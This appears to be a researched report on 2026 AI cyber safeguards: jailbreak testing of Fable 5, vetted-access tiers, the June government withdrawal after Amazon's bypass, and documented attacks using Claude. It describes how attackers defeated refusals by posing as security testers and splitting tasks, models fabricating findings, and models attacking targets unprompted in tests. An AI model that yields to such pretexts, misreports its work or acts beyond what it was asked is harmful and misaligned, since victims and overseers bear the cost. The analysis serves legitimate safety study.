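| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5 | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, and about five seeking a universal one | One working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
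| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable alone; four with a weaker model's help; no universal jailbreak |

AISI's first result is the least favorable to Anthropic, since a few hours is much less than several days. But an answer to one question is less useful to an attacker than a completed attack, and the safeguards held up better on the longer tasks. AISI also cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so the hours don't measure how robust Fable is compared with other models. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

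Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreaks. AISI had gotten the model to comply with the same kind of request within hours. The results probably differ because developers can train against public jailbreaks, whereas AISI's experts were looking for new ones. A perfect score against known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker.

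AISI's longer record suggests that safeguards are improving. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A criminal group with the right skills could still spend that long on an attempt.

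The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic retrained a classifier in response to the Amazon report. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't report testing hours or success rates, so this endorsement is hard to compare with AISI's more detailed findings.

The public bounty's 1,000 hours covered about 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick tries. Participants also couldn't automate their work as fully as a real attacker could. Anthropic's smaller private competition, on Fable itself, received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

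A model may still have a weakness even after 2,000 failed attempts to find one. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes that later attackers will try the same sorts of things as the testers, but someone with a new idea may succeed quickly.

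Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this does not necessarily rule out a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July, bases a jailbreak's severity on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher finds and keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. Under the basic scoring, a universal jailbreak could therefore fall short of Critical just because its finder hadn't told anyone else, although Anthropic can raise a rating at its discretion.

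## Vetted access for security professionals

A classifier can't tell the hospital technician from a thief who sends the same files, but only the technician can prove that she works for the hospital. Vetted access relies on this difference. The developer checks a user's identity and work, then gives that user a model with fewer restrictions.

Banks have had a similar problem for much longer. A $9,000 transfer looks the same whether the money came from selling a car or selling drugs, so the law makes banks identify their customers and watch for unusual payments. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) uses the banks' abbreviation, KYC ("know your customer"), for the checks that should decide who gets more advanced abilities. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because regulators can fine a bank for careless checks, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly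 write their own rules. Banks can also sometimes freeze the money when they discover a fraud, whereas nobody can take back a working exploit.

When a developer has a good public filter and gives vetted users wider access, most of the remaining misuse depends on how well it chooses and monitors those users. In the earlier invented example, the stricter filter missed one of 1,000 malicious requests and wrongly blocked 79,920 harmless ones. Suppose the developer now approves the people behind 60% of the harmless requests and, by mistake, those behind 1% of the malicious ones. If approved users get an answer to everything, the number of harmless requests blocked falls to about 32,000, but the number of malicious requests answered rises from one to 11, ten of them from approved accounts.

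### Anthropic's route from 50 partners to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software for flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group largely lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

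Even with 200 members, Glasswing reached only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools. A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security teams use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks but gave them no access to Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

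| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
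| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) described eligible researchers as people with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's current list of what to prepare for this tier doesn't include one. Anyone on a paid plan can apply, so the technician could plausibly have Mythos 5.2 within a few days.

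Red Team Access requires more evidence. A penetration testing firm must show a credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A company's own red team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

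Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which gives that government a say in who can use the least restricted version of Anthropic's model, including abroad. Its approval is unlikely to be a formality, since in June it used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier without new approval for current models.

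### What approved users may do

Some blocks remain after approval. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. It also requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption.

Anthropic checked the boundaries between tiers with CyScenarioBench, the test of complete attacks. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the public version's safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt, while those for Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 trials. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. A classifier would therefore still monitor the technician's work, but for most attacks by a Red Team user, Anthropic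 depends on having chosen the right people and on reviewing their logs.

Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Firms usually offer a managed service, in which their staff run the model and the client receives a finished report or patched code. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers write their own prompts, and it may remove firms that serve customers without approval.

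Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies these rules on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit instead. This is a sensible way to reach small companies with no security staff, although a thief who submitted somebody else's code could also use a list of unpatched flaws.

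### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a broader group of users. In February 2026, it launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduced the blocks on security work for users who verified their identity. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled programs. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

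Government agencies had to pass the same vetting as companies, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary users had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders had the same model with fewer blocks. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive, with little extra ability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the last two levels using a request to test an exploit against a named live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack program and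 tried it on a test system. The request did not show who owned the website, so the model's compliance depended entirely on OpenAI's earlier vetting of the user.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into the Daybreak Blue and Red tiers and put its specialised Cyber models in Red. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical. Selected Red customers got the model first, with the rest to follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the staged release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if malicious users obtained it.

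OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help keep an honest tester's agent off other companies' machines, but it probably helps less against a user who lies about which systems are in scope.

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped approaches since April, when Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations and OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of individuals. Anthropic now offers its strongest model, with some blocks still in place, to individuals who can prove their identity. OpenAI restricts its most capable security model to customers it has selected.

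### What the programmes have found and fixed

In Glasswing's first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Between April and July, partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. That total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

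It is much less clear how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Todd reports that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed a figure. The best public record covers Anthropic's own, separate scans of open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals copied in May, and Anthropic updated its totals in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
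|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. Some of those open reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. But these errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, so the 5,087 reports are a small part of what maintainers may eventually have to deal with.

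Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, gave a much lower figure of 0.8%, counting 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. However, most of those findings had not reached Anthropic's public ledger, and maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 202 fixes are 7.4% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger.

Too few people are available to check and repair code. Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, using an older model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

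The severity ratings also deserve some scepticism. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, well below the 89% exact agreement on severity that Carlini and colleagues reported from a smaller sample in April. VulnCheck called the model's scores inflated and urged Anthropic to publish its scoring method.

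OpenAI's published results are harder to compare. OpenAI credits its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for serious flaws by April, but that tool is separate from the models offered through vetted access. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla began fixing them soon after receiving the reports.

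In October, Anthropic's *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The programme was supposed to give defenders a head start, but that helps little with flaws that are still unpatched when attackers get similar models.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and outsiders

In the best-documented failure of restricted access, the users bypassed customer vetting. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online chat channel had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group got in partly because one member worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. However, The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration,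 and the demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access.

The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks. Still, people outside the roughly 50 organisations Anthropic had carefully chosen were able to use it for two weeks. Either Anthropic's monitoring didn't detect them or the company failed to cut them off. The rules it has published since concern customers, so they don't show whether its suppliers now face equally strict checks.

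A more ordinary danger is that a criminal steals an approved tester's password and gains the tester's permissions. Both companies therefore require, or will soon require, phishing-resistant login, which uses something a fake login page can't copy, such as a physical security key. OpenAI has required it since June for individuals using its most permissive models, and says its version also turns off passwords and tightens account recovery. Anthropic requires it for its upper two tiers, but Defense Access users can use weaker forms of two-step login until 15 December.

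For organisations, many of these protections depend on an attestation, a formal statement that they are in place. Software can check some of them. For example, if a Red Team customer gives more than 75 people access, Anthropic's console cuts off all the customer's access until the number comes down. But the console can't verify whether a background check was thorough or whether two colleagues share a laptop.

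A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because the employee has permission to use the model. Specialized Access allows 25 users per organisation, so 200 organisations could have 5,000 users. If one in 1,000 were willing to misuse the model (an invented rate), the least restricted tier would include five such people. Background checks and limits on user numbers reduce the risk, and retained logs might help catch someone who attacks repeatedly.

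### Defenders who don't get access

Vetting can also exclude people who need the help. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. Independent maintainers then receive reports of flaws found by other people's models, without access to the same models to help fix them.

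This criticism fits GPT-6 Cyber and the original Glasswing better than Anthropic's present programme, which lets individual maintainers apply for Defense Access. Anthropic also offers free scans to open-source projects and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them. But credits don't give volunteer maintainers more time, and scans produce more reports for them to handle. Penetration testers who work alone still can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record.

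Foreign defenders face different obstacles. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access or divert the model to another use. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, but hospitals in a country with an untrustworthy government also have software flaws to fix. According to a Korean forum's summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified American organisations until October. If that is right, many defenders abroad were excluded for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

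The broader objection is that private companies are deciding who may defend themselves. OpenAI raised it in April, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its answer was to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Clear criteria make favouritism harder and let applicants know what to prepare. But OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and it picked the first users of GPT-6 Cyber.

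Anthropic also keeps broad discretion. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually be the best place to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could hear appeals and apply one standard across companies, though it would still have to refuse some people who meant no harm. Opening the models to everyone would avoid those refusals but would also give attackers access.

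### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

There is very little direct evidence that vetting keeps out people who would misuse the models. Neither Anthropic's programme rules nor OpenAI's announcements from February to May include a count of rejected applicants or removed members. Even a count of rejections would be hard to interpret, because it would include honest people with poor paperwork.

The CyScenarioBench results show that the tiers block different amounts of work once a user is approved, but they don't measure how hard it is to get approved. A better test of the vetting would be to hire people to apply under false pretences and count how many are approved, just as companies hire red teams to attack their classifiers.

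A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) says that Claude blocked his work in the morning and that Anthropic approved him the same afternoon, under the original Cyber Verification Program. Approval this fast helps a defender in the middle of an incident. It may also mean that Anthropic checked little beyond his identity and a description of his work, though a researcher with a public record might be easy to verify.

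By September, according to Garrity's figures, attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities that Anthropic or Glasswing members had found, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. So the programme's discoveries don't seem to have leaked to attackers on a large scale. But a criminal with an approved account would probably look for new flaws instead of using ones that developers already knew about, and these figures wouldn't include such an attack.

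Vetting may work mainly as a deterrent. A consultant who has shown Anthropic her passport, and whose prompts the company keeps, would risk her career by using her account to attack someone. Vetting does much less to deter a person using a stolen account, or one whose own government would protect them from prosecution.

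## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Classifiers and vetting both fail sometimes, so somebody has to decide how serious a failure justifies withdrawing a model. Three days after Claude Fable 5's release, the US government decided it should be withdrawn because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. All of Fable's customers lost access for almost three weeks.

### From release to return

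Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted defenders. Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, is one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Its researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

After the government learned of the researchers' report, Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic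 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI models.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

An export control was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works as well for American criminals as for foreign ones. The directive would have let American criminals keep using Fable. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

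On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but Anthropic had vetted its users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, so much of what the public knows about its reasoning comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials believed somebody had found a way to jailbreak Fable.

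That would understandably have alarmed officials. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards were supposed to keep that ability from the public, and somebody had got past them within three days. On 12 June, officials probably couldn't tell how much more the same method would unlock. If it had unlocked most of what Mythos can do, attackers could have used each day of delay to collect exploits that nobody could take back.

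Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few simple, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private companies had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

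That argument is convincing against a rule that allows no bypass of a model's safeguards, since AISI has got past those of every system it has tested. But officials may have had a narrower rule in mind, such as one that applies only to models exceptionally good at attacks. Because the letter didn't explain the concern, Anthropic had to guess which rule it was arguing against.

The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

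### Whether weaker models could do the same

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. It also tested eight other models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model not skilled enough at attacks to warrant restriction.

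This is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because the same method might have worked on harder flaws. Suppose Fable could find 100 flaws in a large program and weaker models could find 80 of them. If a bypass unlocked all 100 and researchers demonstrated it on five at random, there would be about a 32% chance that weaker models could find all five. The bypass would then look harmless even though it gave attackers 20 flaws they couldn't have found otherwise.

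The figures are invented, but a comparison like this does cover only what the researchers tried. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and didn't report in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much help each got in finding the right part of the code.

Anthropic called Amazon's result a borderline case, meaning that the bypass unlocked a task Fable blocks only as a safety margin. That description fits the list of flaws better than it fits the exploit demonstration. Anthropic later published categories that class exploit development as high-risk work, which Fable's classifiers are supposed to block. Haiku 4.5 can also write the demonstration, so it is probably not dangerous, but Fable still did something close to what Anthropic had promised to prevent.

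### The security professionals' letter

Many people who defend computer systems took Anthropic's side. On 14 June, they sent an open letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the order. The letter had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it because he feared the order would set a precedent for barring American models from defensive security research.

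According to SC Media, a trade news site, the signatories argued that the bypass only allowed security reviews of code, which they didn't consider an offensive ability. They also said other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could do the same work. If they were right, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers still had equivalent ones.

The letter also described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This seems wrong for the version without safeguards. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was the best model at this, and the company's Firefox tests had shown a huge advantage over its earlier models in writing exploits. Stamos also said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody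 could ask Fable to find every security flaw in the Linux kernel, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

The case for restoring Fable therefore depended on the bypass leaving most of the Mythos abilities out of reach, not on Mythos being ordinary. Stamos's account supports the view that the bypass did leave most of them out of reach.

AI Village, a hacking and AI research community, took a more moderate position in *On Fable and Export Controls*. It had helped draft the letter, but it accepted that countries have a right to regulate AI companies and asked for a more transparent, evidence-based process.

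### The retrained classifier

While Fable was offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier stops it in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought highly of the safeguards before and after the change. This suggests that CAISI's researchers didn't see the June bypass as a sign of general weakness.

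Anthropic doesn't say how much more often the new classifier interrupts programmers doing harmless coding and debugging, so nobody outside the company can weigh those interruptions against the benefit. If Anthropic's own comparison is right, the change blocked something that eight other models would do anyway, and the main benefit may have been making Fable available again.

It is also unclear why the government lifted the order. Officials may have accepted the comparison tests, insisted on the new classifier, or valued the promises about future testing that Anthropic announced the same day.

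### What one case can establish

The June case shows that safeguards can withstand thousands of hours of testing and still fail, in at least a minor way, within days of release. It also shows that a government can quickly remove a commercial model, and that a company that can't check users' nationality may have to cut off everyone. One case is enough to support these conclusions because they are about what can happen.

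A report about Fable alone can't show how often such failures happen or whether rival models were any safer. A model with excellent safeguards may also attract more researchers, and so more reports, than one with weak safeguards. A fair comparison requires testing several models in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but less than $300 was enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI published these results in late July, after Anthropic had changed the classifier, so they may make Fable look slightly safer than it was on 12 June. Still, they make it unlikely that Fable was the weakest of the four when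 the government acted.

No one can tell from this case whether the suspension prevented an attack. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days. The order is easier to defend as a precaution on 12 June, when it was uncertain how much the bypass made possible, than two weeks later, when Anthropic had shown that Haiku could reproduce Amazon's most serious findings.

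### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Part of the problem in June was that the two sides had no shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. The security industry rates the severity of ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July.

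The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The table applies them to two invented cases.

| Criterion | What it measures | A minor case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Low: a slightly clearer account of a flaw than a free scanner gives | High: working exploits for flaws that nobody has reported |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero: one flaw in one program | High: many programs and most steps of an attack |
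| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | Low: hours of skilled prompting and many retries | High: works on the first try for a beginner |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Zero: one trusted researcher knows it and has kept it confidential | High: anyone can find it online |

Anthropic adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The minor case would rank at or near the bottom and the severe one at the top.

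Capability gain concerns skill in security, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting AI models. Capability gain is highest when the model's answers would speed up an expert, and lower when an expert has to sort the good answers from the bad. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits could still score low on ease of weaponisation if only a few people can make it work.

The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic might raise it if a fix would take a long time, or if an attacker could combine the method with another unfixed jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

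A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score zero or close to it, so under this scale it would hardly have justified recalling a model. But the scale has the same weakness as the comparison tests, because a bypass tested only on easy flaws could score zero before anyone assessed how broadly it works.

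A shared scale also leaves open who assigns the scores. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks researchers report, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act at all. Gleave has better contacts than most researchers because he leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A researcher who disagreed with a company's score could at least say which of the four criteria the company had got wrong, but the company could still ignore the objection.

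The commentary *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, argues that a standard is needed because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations have to decide which ones to deal with first. The security industry took two decades to learn the same lesson about software flaws.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system is modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic's partners on that draft included other large developers, so the Forum's version probably builds on it. Five months after the dispute it was still a proposal, and even with a common rating, governments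 would still have to decide at which level to withdraw a model.

### Government testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before the export-control directive, the White House issued an executive order on promoting advanced AI innovation and security. Anthropic had worked with several agencies while they developed the approach behind it. Among other things, the order set up a clearinghouse where government agencies jointly handle information about software vulnerabilities.

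When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic made further commitments. If a new model substantially advances what AI can do in an area that matters for national security, Anthropic will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help with the testing. Anthropic will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

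Early access gives officials time to raise concerns before millions of people depend on a model. But it might not have prevented the June dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much a newly discovered bypass mattered, and the commitments don't specify what test result or jailbreak would be serious enough to stop a release.

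In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Secrecy may make it harder for attackers to learn what the government looks for. It also means that a hospital or bank that builds its security work around a model can't judge how likely the government is to take that model away.

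At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed White House commitments on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the result as continued self-regulation. Anthropic had asked in June for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

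## Attacks and accidents reported so far

Anthropic knew of no attack that had used the June bypass of Fable 5, but attackers had by then been using the company's older models in break-ins for about a year. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigators. In 2026, models also attacked real targets during tests without being asked to. They broke into organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and targeted people during a test by a British government institute.

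### Chinese spies and Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers got login details, system settings and sensitive internal data, and had Claude search one technology company's databases for proprietary information.

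Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic based the percentage partly on the pace and volume of requests, and a program that sends several requests a second will dominate any such count. The figure is therefore good evidence that the attackers saved a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that human decisions were unimportant.

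The model's refusal training failed because the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences, which Claude couldn't check, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The attack went on long enough for account monitoring to detect it, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. By then the attackers had already got into some of their targets and had apparently passed their access to other teams, and banning their Claude accounts could not remove them from those networks.

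Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. One criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2026 had set up his system to retest the agents' findings before adding them to a report, so the obstacle may be shrinking.

### Five operations from 2026

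Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes these as the company's most notable cases, not typical ones. The table summarises five of them.

| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | Targets | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Spies with links to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, software for a military drone's vision system, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
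| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment | Technology providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one provider, including millions of payment card records, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency, and several zero-days in a major security product |
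| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel booking and financial technology companies, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI vendor's access keys |
| A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into systems for political reasons), working alone | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations | Access to at least 14 of them, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of donors and members |

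Two of these cases involve new software flaws. The Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for vulnerabilities around the clock, and its work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group used its own test machines to confirm several flaws in the security product. It also tried to exploit several governments' network equipment. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those attempts succeeded.

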